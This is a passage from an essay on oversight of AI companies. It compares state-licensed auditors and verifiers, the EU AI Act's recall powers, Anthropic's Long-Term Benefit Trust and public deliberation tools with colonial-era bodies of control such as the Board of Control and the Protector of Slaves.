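California's AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires. It would also limit their financial ties to the companies they audit and let the public report misconduct. Trinidad's order of 1824 similarly barred the Protector of Slaves from owning a plantation. But the Protector held a salaried public office, whereas an enrolled auditor would still need to find clients. Gujarat's auditors also had to hold certificates, but this did little to make them honest. Registration makes it possible to strike off dishonest auditors, but only after they have been caught.

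SB 813 would have the state approve private bodies to verify that AI systems meet safety standards. In the original 2025 version, a company with a certificate would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark argued for licensed private regulators in general in 2023. In their proposal, government would set the results it wanted, and private regulators would compete to find better ways of achieving them. Such bodies could probably hire specialists and revise their tests faster than a legislature can.

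But companies would also choose among the verifiers. Suppose one verifier rejects 30% of borderline models and another rejects 10%. A developer with a borderline model will prefer the second, and the first will lose business unless it becomes more lenient. The state could withdraw approval from lax verifiers, but it might not recognise them until after an accident.

The legal defence is the part most like Mill's argument. It would have taken some power from injured people and judges and relied on experts to protect the injured instead. The League's approval similarly helped France defend its rule in Syria, although Syrians had no right to sue in the first place. A certificate that a court could consider, but that never blocked a claim, would keep most of the expertise and still let injured people sue.

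### A regulator that can recall a model

The European Union's AI Act gives the Commission direct powers over general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, ask for access to source code, and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also restrict or recall a model, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A 3% fine is about eleven days' revenue, so the power to keep a model off the European market is probably the greater threat.

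The Commission resembles the Board of Control but can investigate directly, while the Board had to trust the Company's papers. The Commission can also choose and pay an evaluator without the AI company's consent, which none of the voluntary arrangements allows.

The Act mainly covers models that companies place on the European market, so it may miss internal research models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Companies can also withhold a product from Europe. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code for these models in 2025, complaining that the rules would hold back development. European governments want AI investment too, so the Commission may hesitate to use its strongest powers, much as the Board's ministers hesitated to give up the gains of conquest.

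Europeans have some control over the Commission through the Parliament, which can dismiss it. In his first paper, Rost cites scholars who think this still leaves too little political contest over what the Commission does. It is much more control than Indian cultivators had over their colonial rulers, but people outside Europe are in something like the cultivators' position, since they depend on a regulator they can't vote against.

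### A trust above the shareholders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closest to the permanent body Mill wanted. Its trustees own no shares in the company, and their task is to hold the company to its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. Anthropic chose the first trustees, who choose their own successors. The number of directors the trust can elect grew in stages towards a majority of the board. Supporters argue that directors who were not elected by investors will find it easier to put safety before profit.

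The trust has the problem that Burke and Mill left unsolved. It is meant to benefit all of humanity, but a hospital patient, for example, can't sue the trustees for neglecting her. Shareholders have more power, because a large enough majority can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, complained in 2024 that Anthropic had not published the exact terms, so outsiders could not tell how secure the trust was. Anthropic's shareholders might abolish the trust if it became inconvenient, as Parliament did with the body Mill admired.

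Unlike Mill's body, trustees who elect directors do not run the company from day to day. They also need to know when to act and be able to enforce their decisions. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which did not answer to investors, dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. A trust with the legal power to elect a majority of directors could meet the same resistance, especially if it had not first explained its reasons to the staff.

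### Asking the public

Stanger's favourite example of public participation is Taiwan, where the government has used Pol.is, an online tool that lets thousands of people vote on one another's short statements and shows which statements have support across groups that otherwise disagree. Stanger argues that this lets democracy keep pace with technology. Pol.is can collect opinions quickly, but officials still decide what to do with them.

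AI companies have tried something similar. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a model. Anthropic then trained a model on the results. Rost cites this line of research as evidence that principles from the public can guide AI as effectively as those written by experts, which counts against the claim that ordinary people have nothing useful to contribute. But the participants were choosing how a chatbot should behave, not whether the company should build a more dangerous one, and Anthropic was free to ignore them.

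India's legislative council had the same limit after the reforms of 1909 added more elected Indian members. They could question officials and propose resolutions, but the government kept enough votes to defeat their proposals. In 1911 one of these members, G. K. Gokhale, introduced a bill to let local authorities make primary schooling compulsory, and the council voted it down the following year.

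Critics of giving such panels real power say that most people can't judge a model's code, and that well-organised groups could dominate the discussion. Random selection would reduce the risk of domination. Panel members would not need to judge code themselves, just as the Javanese villagers who used auditors' findings against their village head did not need to measure gravel. A randomly chosen panel of hospital patients could hear from an evaluator and the company, then decide whether to hold back a model with a known chance of helping attackers for another two months. The panel might still make a bad decision, but the company would have to persuade the people who would bear the risk.
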